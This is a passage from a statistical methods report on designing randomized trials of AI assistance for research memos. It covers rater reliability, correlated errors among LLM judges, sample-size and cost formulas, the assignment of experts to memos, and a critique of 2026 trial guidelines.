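As k grows, this number approaches 1/r. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences relate, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The models' errors correlated at 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth no more than 2.6 independent judges. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question.

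More capable models do not solve this. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked AI judges which of two responses was better and compared their answers with trusted labels. They used three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) and a six-model panel that added three Gemini models.

| Panel | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
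|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three frontier models from different companies | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven models | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three frontier models averaged 92% accuracy individually, so voting gained them only about one percentage point. Using models from different companies did not help much either, since frontier models from different companies shared errors about as much as the three Gemini models did. Adding the small models doubled the panel's equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, because their errors were almost unrelated to those of the frontier models. But the full panel was less accurate than the best three, because the small models were right only 66% of the time. On a second dataset, where the frontier models had less of an advantage, the full panel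 was the most accurate.

A different type of AI judge may not make independent errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how language models and two "decision models" scored work against rubrics, and found that the two kinds of judge made correlated errors. It suggests several causes, including similar training and overly literal reading of the rubric, but its data can't separate them. Some of the apparent errors may also be cases where the human raters disagreed.

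These results make a high ICC between models hard to interpret. The Spearman–Brown formula treats whatever raters have in common as the true score. If the organizers want to know what experts think of the memos, a mistake all the models share is an error, but an ICC calculated from the models' scores counts it as part of the true score. Organizers who want to use models as raters should therefore compare the models' scores with experts' scores on a sample of the trial's own memos.

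For AI safety research, averaging models' ratings does not yet look promising. Most models did little better than guessing on TASTE, so their average would draw on little accurate judgment. They also shared a weakness. The rubric told raters not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models' explanations suggested that this still drove 42% of their choices between proposals for the same question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on these 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. That is a small sample, but fixing a shared weakness could easily help more than adding models that also have it.

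In a trial of AI assistance, a model rater might also miss the kinds of mistakes the assistant makes. Its scores would then favor the assisted arm, and adding similar models would not remove the bias.

### Improving each rating

Organizers can also try to reduce the number of raters they need by making each rating more reliable. Raising ρ₁ from 0.22 to 0.30 cuts the panel needed for a reliability of 0.8 from fifteen raters to ten.

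Training raters together is one way to make their ratings more reliable. In *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?*, Zhi, Long and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI-written interpretations help people analyze poems. Two graders with English degrees attended two-hour calibration sessions, where they scored pilot responses and agreed on how to apply the rubric. They then independently scored the work of 70 participants. The single-rater ICC was 0.76 for both interpretation quality and writing quality.

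That is far higher than most ratings of research, but it doesn't show how much the training helped, because Zhi and colleagues don't report an ICC from before the training. The 70 participants came from all three arms of the experiment, and AI assistance raised scores considerably, so reliability within each arm was probably lower. The psychiatrists who rated mental-health responses also practised together, but they still disagreed widely. Training probably works better when raters are unsure how to apply a standard than when they disagree about what the standard should be.

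Training, like discussion, can create shared errors. Two graders who settle on an unusual reading of the rubric will agree with each other and disagree with everyone else. Organizers could check for this by giving the same rubric and a sample of the memos to an expert who did not attend the training.

A clearer rubric can settle some questions before raters start talking. In the grant panels that Pier and colleagues studied, the nine-point scale had one adjective per score, with no explanation of how an "exceptional" application differed from an "outstanding" one. Reviewers worked this out during their meetings, and Pier and colleagues think these conversations contributed to the differences between panels. Writing down what each score means, with examples from a pilot, would give every panel the same definitions from the start. These definitions wouldn't settle whether a technique will generalize,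 which was the largest source of disagreement in TASTE.

The choice of raters matters too. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* describes a proposal to have a few highly qualified readers assess every grant application in their specialty. Using the same readers throughout removes differences in harshness from the comparison, which in the memo trial would raise ρ₁ from 0.23 to 0.28. Baig and colleagues recommend that future studies assign researchers to their own narrow areas. Specialists should misread less and know more of the earlier work, although they may share more assumptions.

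Confidence filters are riskier because they change which outputs the study covers. In TASTE, adding a requirement that scores differ by at least two points raised agreement from 68% to 83%, but it left only 18 of the 58 comparisons. This makes sense for a benchmark, which needs pairs with a clear answer, but a trial has to measure the effect on all the memos, including those that experts find hard to judge.

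Keeping only the ratings that experts feel confident about can hide a real benefit. Suppose experts feel confident only about very weak memos, and the assistant turns half of the memos that would have been very weak into average ones. The filter would discard the improved memos and leave only very weak ones in both arms, so the arms would look equally bad.

Organizers can use experts' confidence in their scores without discarding any memos. If the first expert is unsure about a memo, the organizers could send it to one or two more experts and average all the scores.

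## How many outputs and raters should a study plan for?

If ratings are as noisy as in the research-ideas study, a trial with one rater per output needs about 285 outputs in each arm to detect a true effect of 0.5. With five raters per output, it needs about 107, and with perfectly reliable scores it would need 63. These figures are for 80% power and the usual 5% significance threshold.

They follow from the test statistic, which averages about δ√ρₖ × √(n/2) over repeated trials with n outputs per arm. That average has to lie far enough above the significance threshold to leave room for bad luck. Setting it equal to z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β and solving for n gives

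n = 2(z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² / (δ²ρₖ)

Here z₁₋α/₂ is the significance threshold, 1.96 for a 5% test, and z₁₋β is the extra margin needed to reach the chosen power, 0.84 for 80%. The table uses a true effect of 0.5 and a single-rater reliability of 0.22.

| Raters per output | Reliability of the average | Outputs per arm | Total ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 285 | 570 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 137 | 820 |
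| 5 | 0.59 | 107 | 1,070 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 85 | 1,700 |

Using three raters per output instead of one halves the number of outputs needed. Going from five raters to ten reduces the number needed by only 22 outputs per arm and requires about 630 more ratings. The gains are smaller when single measurements are fairly reliable. *Two to five repeated measurements per patient reduced the required sample size* found that, in a trial of patients with rheumatic diseases, three measurements per patient cut the required sample by 21% and five cut it by 27%.

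### The cheapest number of raters

If the total number of ratings were the only limit, one rater per output would always be best. Rating a new output reduces both rater noise and the effect of chance differences between the outputs in each arm, while rating the same output again reduces only rater noise. *Power, Dominance, and Constraint* similarly concludes that in psychology experiments, adding people raises power more than adding trials per person.

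But outputs cost money too. Cleary and Linn (1968), in *Choice of Test Length and Sample Size to Maximize Power*, studied the same trade-off for mental tests, where a fixed budget can buy longer tests or more people to take them. For ratings, suppose an output costs c_o and a rating costs c_r. The whole trial then costs 2n(c_o + kc_r). The number of outputs, n, is proportional to 1/ρₖ, which equals 1 + (1 − ρ₁)/(kρ₁), so the total cost is proportional to

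(1 + (1 − ρ₁)/(kρ₁)) × (c_o + kc_r)

Multiplying this out leaves two terms that depend on k. One is kc_r, which rises as raters are added, and the other is c_o(1 − ρ₁)/(kρ₁), which falls. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

k = √((c_o / c_r) × (1 − ρ₁)/ρ₁)

If a memo costs $2,000 in researchers' time and a rating costs $100, the cost ratio is 20. With a reliability of 0.22, the formula gives 8.4, or about eight raters.

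| Raters per memo | Memos in total | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 571 | $1,199,000 |
| 3 | 274 | $630,000 |
| 5 | 215 | $537,000 |
| 8 | 181 | $507,000 |
| 15 | 155 | $543,000 |

The cost hardly changes near its minimum at eight raters, so the organizers don't need precise prices. Using five to fifteen raters costs at most 7% more than using eight, but using only one would more than double the cost.

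When outputs are cheap, as in a study comparing memos that two AI systems write for $10 each, the formula gives 0.6 raters per memo, which in practice means one. At this reliability, one rater per output is cheapest whenever an output costs less than about 56% of the cost of a rating. The organizers should still have a random subset of the memos scored at least twice to estimate the reliability.

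### Allowing for noise twice

The δ in the sample-size formula is the true effect, but earlier studies usually report the observed effect d. Someone who substitutes d for δ and then divides by the reliability corrects for the same noise twice.

Suppose an earlier study with one rater per output found a d of 0.23, and the new trial will use the same kind of ratings. The right calculation is 15.7/d², which gives about 285 outputs per arm. Dividing by 0.22 again gives about 1,300, which might persuade the organizers to abandon a feasible trial. If the new trial will use a different number of raters, they should first correct the old effect with the old reliability and then plan with the new one:

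n = 2(z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² × ρ_old / (d² × ρ_new)

With five raters per output, this gives the 107 in the table.

The opposite mistake is to plan with an effect corrected for unreliability but ignore the unreliability of the new study's ratings. A trial planned this way for a true effect of 0.5 would have 63 outputs per arm and, with one rater per output, only about a 25% chance of detecting the effect. Either way, if the earlier study attracted attention because its result was significant, its d is probably too high.

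The organizers can avoid the whole problem by planning in points. If Δ is the smallest gain they care about and σ_X is the standard deviation within arms of the scores they will analyze, the formula becomes

n = 2(z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² × σ_X² / Δ²

For a half-point gain and one expert per memo, the memo trial's variance of 3.1 gives 195 memos per arm.

### Which experts should score which memos

The figure of 195 memos per arm counts differences in the experts' harshness as noise. The organizers can mostly prevent this noise by having every expert score equal numbers of assisted and unassisted memos, so that the differences cancel when the arms are compared. The variance then falls from 3.1 to 2.5, and the trial needs 157 memos per arm. The analysis has to include a term for each expert, or it will still treat harshness as noise.

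The worst arrangement is to give each arm its own experts. With three experts for the assisted memos and three others for the unassisted ones, chance differences in harshness would typically shift the raw difference between arms by about 0.63 points, more than the gain the trial is designed to detect. Extra memos would not reduce that error. Harshness can also be a much larger problem than in the memo trial. *Confidence Bounds and Power for the Reliability of Observational Measures* (Shin and Raudenbush, 2015) uses ratings of American preschool classes in which harshness had a variance of 0.29, compared with 0.11 for real differences between classes.

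Not every expert has to read every memo. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, show that when each person can make only a limited number of judgments, a study gains power if different people judge different items, because it then covers more items. They suggest dividing raters and items into separate groups when judgments are burdensome. In the memo trial, one panel of five experts could score ten assisted and ten unassisted memos, and other panels could each score ten more of each kind. Raters' harshness would still cancel out within each panel, because the same experts score both kinds of memo.

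### The limit set by a small panel

Experts can also differ in how much they favor assisted work. One might think the assistant adds a full point while another sees no improvement. Having every expert score both arms doesn't cancel this disagreement, because the experts disagree about the difference between the arms. In the audiology study, one rater favored the AI by more than three times as much as another, and chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

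Suppose experts think, on average, that the assistant adds 0.5 points, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points across experts. Sampling p experts for the panel contributes 0.5/√p to the standard error. Adding memos makes the estimate of each expert's opinion more precise, but it doesn't make the panel more representative. The table shows the highest power a trial could reach with unlimited memos.

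| Experts | Error from the choice of experts | Maximum power |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.29 points | 18% |
| 5 | 0.22 points | 40% |
| 10 | 0.16 points | 80% |
| 20 | 0.11 points | 99% |

Judd and colleagues call this kind of ceiling surprising because many researchers assume that a large enough sample will ensure adequate power. They discuss studies in which many people judge a few faces or words. In one area of psychology, studies averaged 80 participants but only 12 things to judge. Trials of AI assistance tend to have the opposite imbalance, with many outputs and few raters, but the same mathematics applies.

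An analysis that ignores differences in experts' preferences will too often find benefits that other experts wouldn't see. If three experts score all hundred memos and the average expert in the field sees no benefit, such an analysis will show a significant difference about 22% of the time instead of 5%. The organizers could legitimately ask only what these three experts think, which would remove the ceiling, but their conclusion would then apply only to the panel.

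For a fixed total number of ratings, it is better to have many experts each score a few memos than to have a few experts score many.

### Having each researcher work both ways

The organizers could ask each researcher to write one memo with the assistant and one without, instead of assigning each person to one arm. Good researchers would then raise the average rating in both arms equally. This design needs fewer outputs, but noisy ratings cancel much of the reduction.

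*Cohen's d_z makes me dizzy when considering measurement error* (2023) works out the variance of the difference between one person's two scores. Putting that variance into the sample-size formula gives the number of researchers:

N = 2(z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² × (1/ρₖ − r) / δ²

where r is the correlation between the true scores of a researcher's two memos. If r is 0.5 and the true effect is 0.5, the numbers are as follows.

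| Ratings | Researchers writing two memos each | Memos with separate arms | Memos with both per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater (0.22) | 254 | 571 | 508 |
| Eight raters (0.69) | 59 | 181 | 118 |
| Perfect | 31 | 126 | 63 |

The share of memos saved is r × ρₖ, which is 50% with perfect ratings but 11% with one rater per memo. The saving in researchers is much larger, which could matter more in a field as small as AI safety.

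Asking researchers for an earlier memo and adjusting for its score has the same weakness. *The Contributions of Reliability and Pretests to Effective Assessment* (Bacon, 2004) shows that reliable measures and pretests can each reduce the sample a study needs. But with a reliability of 0.22, the scores of a researcher's two memos would correlate at only 0.11, and adjusting for the earlier one would reduce the sample by about 1%. If eight raters scored every memo, including the earlier ones, the reduction would be 12%, too little to justify paying for so many extra memos.

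Judd and colleagues warn that putting people in both conditions can also produce order and carryover effects. A researcher who has just used the assistant might reuse its ideas or memo structure when working alone, which would shrink the measured benefit. The organizers should have each researcher write on two different problems, vary which problem goes with the assistant, and randomize the order. This design balances practice effects but doesn't remove carryover, so assigning each researcher to only one condition is safer if the assistant is likely to teach people something.

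Researchers who use this design should also choose their standardized effect carefully. Dividing the mean difference by the standard deviation of the within-person differences gives d_z, which depends on r as well as on reliability. The ordinary d divides by the standard deviation within arms, which keeps it comparable with trials that use separate arms. In the one-rater example, noise shrinks d_z to 35% of its true value and d to 47%.

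### Planning from a pilot

Most pilots are too small to pin down the reliability. Shin and Raudenbush give a confidence interval for the reliability of a k-rater average when every rater scores every output:

1 − (1 − ρ̂ₖ) × F

The two limits use the upper and lower 2.5% points of an F distribution with J − 1 and (J − 1)(k − 1) degrees of freedom, where J is the number of outputs. Suppose two experts each score 20 memos and the estimated reliability is 0.22 for a single rater and 0.36 for their average. The F values are 2.53 and 0.40, so the interval for the average runs from −0.62 to 0.75. For a single rater, the interval is −0.24 to 0.60. If reliability were at the upper limit, a study would need about 105 memos per arm with one expert each, but the lower limit sets no maximum on the number needed. Negative lower limits are common in small pilots. In some of Shin and Raudenbush's simulations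 with two raters, more than a fifth of the lower limits were below zero.

Having five experts rate each of 40 memos would narrow the interval to 0.09–0.39, which is still wide, and would take 200 ratings instead of 40. For a fixed number of ratings, the estimate is most precise with about 1 + 1/ρ₁ raters per output, which is five or six here. AgreeStat also recommends adding outputs instead of raters once a pilot has five raters.

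The organizers can plan on a cautious value instead of the best estimate, such as one that the true reliability has about an 80% chance of exceeding. The lower end of a 95% interval is usually too pessimistic to be useful. For the larger pilot, the 80% value is about 0.16. With one rater per memo, planning on 0.16 instead of 0.22 raises the sample from 285 to 392 per arm. With eight raters, it raises the sample only from 91 to 104, so using several raters also protects the trial against a misleading pilot.

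Cole, Abitante and colleagues (2025) recommend the more thorough approach of running simulations that account for uncertainty in secondary parameters. For the memo trial, this would mean drawing many plausible values for the reliability and for how much experts' preferences differ, simulating a trial with each set of values, and choosing a sample size that usually gives enough power.

A pilot estimates the overall spread of scores much better than it estimates reliability. With 20 memos, the 95% interval for the variance runs from about 0.6 to 2.1 times the estimate, and the required sample size is proportional to the variance. So if the organizers can specify how large a gain in points would matter, even a small pilot gives them a usable estimate of the sample size they need. They need the reliability mainly to choose the number of raters and to correct the standardized effect afterwards.

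### The 2026 guidelines

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends using a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, and planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 when there are no earlier results. It also recommends setting a minimum for agreement between raters, such as an ICC above 0.70. Each precaution is sensible, but a study that follows all of them will require many outputs and ratings.

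The stricter threshold raises z₁₋α/₂ from 1.96 to 2.81, which multiplies the required sample by 1.7. If the true effect is 0.4 and the single-rater reliability is 0.22, the memo trial would need about 230 memos per arm and nine experts to rate each memo. That is about 4,200 ratings, which would cost about $1.3 million at the prices above. The guidelines don't specify whether their 0.3 to 0.4 is an observed or a true effect. If the observed effect is 0.4, the trial would need only 166 memos per arm.

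The argument for 0.005 is that early studies of AI set precedents, that researchers have many chances to make choices that favor a result, and that companies and governments may act on the findings. But with a fixed budget, a stricter threshold misses more real effects. A trial with 80% power at 0.05 has only 50% power at 0.005. The results that pass also exaggerate the effect more, by about 29% on average instead of 12%. The guidelines make the threshold less rigid by telling researchers to report exact p-values and treat them as a continuous measure of evidence, so a p-value of 0.02 would count as suggestive instead of being dismissed. They also allow looser thresholds for direct replications and very large preregistered trials.

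Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research, a limitation acknowledged in the guidelines. They are intended as a starting point for standards, so funders shouldn't reject a trial simply for departing from one of their numbers.

### Should there be a minimum ICC?

Setting a minimum ICC in advance makes organizers deal with bad ratings before they have spent most of their money, and makes a low ICC harder to dismiss later. A low ICC in a pilot may be due to a vague rubric or an expert who has misunderstood the scale. *Manikin-based practice combined with scenario-based simulation for cardiopulmonary resuscitation training*, the protocol for a trial of first-aid teaching, requires its two assessors to reach an ICC of 0.85 on ten practice videos before they start scoring. They then rescore 5% of the videos, and retrain if the ICC drops below 0.80.

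This suits a skill with a correct technique that assessors can learn to recognize. But ten videos are too few to show that the assessors have passed, because if 0.85 is the ICC for a single assessor, its 95% interval would run from about 0.51 to 0.96.

For research memos, a fixed minimum for reliability can rule out good trials. *The Early and Intensive Motor Training for Spinal Cord Injury Trial* argues that reliability matters less in trials than people often assume, because random error doesn't bias the estimate. Patients in that trial rated how well they could do things they had chosen as goals. Nobody knew how reliable those ratings were, but they measured something that mattered to the patients. A strict minimum could lead alignment researchers to score memos on clarity or formatting instead, because experts agree about them.

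A high ICC doesn't guarantee a sensitive trial either. Von Gunten and Bartholow (2021) point out in *Exploring power in response inhibition tasks using the bootstrap* that a reliable measure may be neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting effects. The memo trial's organizers could raise the ICC just by recruiting more varied writers, but that would reduce the trial's power.

Requiring a reliability of at least 0.70 can also waste money. If memos cost $100 each instead of $2,000, the cheapest design has two raters per memo, with a reliability of 0.36, and costs about $104,000. Meeting the 0.70 minimum would take nine raters per memo and cost about $175,000 for the same statistical power.

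The guidelines also don't specify which ICC should exceed 0.70. If they mean the ICC for a single rater, almost none of the research ratings described in earlier sections would pass. If they mean the ICC for the average of several raters, organizers can meet the threshold by adding raters, even ones who make the same mistakes.

A minimum ICC makes the most sense before the trial, when there is still time to fix the rubric or retrain the experts. Once the scores are in, the confidence interval for the raw difference shows how much the noise matters, so discarding the trial because of a low ICC would waste usable evidence. A better requirement for the trial as a whole is a maximum standard error, in points.

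### A plan for the memo trial

Suppose the organizers want to detect a half-point gain, and each memo costs $2,000 and each rating $100. The true-score variance is 0.7 and the error variance, excluding rater harshness, is 1.8, so the reliability of a single rating is 0.28. The study is cheapest with about seven raters per memo, but using five costs only 3% more and makes recruitment easier.

They recruit 200 researchers and randomly assign half to use the assistant, balancing the arms on research experience. Fifty experts form ten panels of five. Each expert scores their panel's 20 memos, ten from each arm, without discussing them with the other members. The experts first practise with the rubric on old memos from outside the trial. The trial uses 1,000 ratings and costs $500,000. If experts' opinions of the gain have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the standard error of the raw difference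 is about 0.16 points.

| | Power at 0.05 | Power at 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| The plan as described | 87% | 60% |
| Single-rater reliability is 0.15, not 0.28 | 76% | 44% |
| Experts differ twice as much about the gain | 69% | 35% |
| 280 memos and 70 experts | 95% | 80% |

The larger version costs $700,000. The extra $200,000 is worth spending if someone will make an important decision based on this trial alone. Otherwise the organizers could run the smaller version and put the savings toward a second trial with new experts and a newer assistant. The trial would have good power, but the five-expert averages would have a reliability of 0.66, just short of the suggested 0.70.

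The first two panels can serve as the pilot. After they score their 40 memos, the organizers check how much the scores vary and how well the experts agree, without looking at which arm each memo came from. If the predicted standard error for the whole trial is above 0.18 points, the largest value that allows 80% power at the 5% threshold, they add panels and memos.

The organizers also run the polishing test for bias toward AI prose, in which a different panel scores a polished copy of each unassisted memo. This adds 500 ratings, or $50,000. Because each copy has the same content as its original, the test can estimate how much polish adds to a memo's score, with a standard error of about 0.1 points.

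Before any writer starts, the organizers should preregister:

- the main outcome, which is the difference between the arms in average overall score, in points, and the model they will use to estimate it, with terms for the memo, the expert and each expert's own view of the gain
- the significance threshold, and what a null result would mean: if the 95% interval lies entirely below half a point, they will conclude that the assistant adds less than that
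- the number of memos and experts, the rule for adding panels, and the largest number they can afford
- the full rubric and the method of assigning memos to experts
- which ICC they will report, and how they will correct the standardized effect if the interval for the reliability includes zero
- how they will use the result of the polishing test
- how they will treat writers who drop out or who use AI in the unassisted arm (the guidelines recommend keeping everyone in their assigned arm for the main analysis)
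- any comparisons between subgroups, labelled as exploratory, since the guidelines estimate that testing whether the assistant helps some researchers more than others takes about four times the sample

According to the guidelines, researchers who have to change the rubric partway through a study should report the results for both the original and the revised version.
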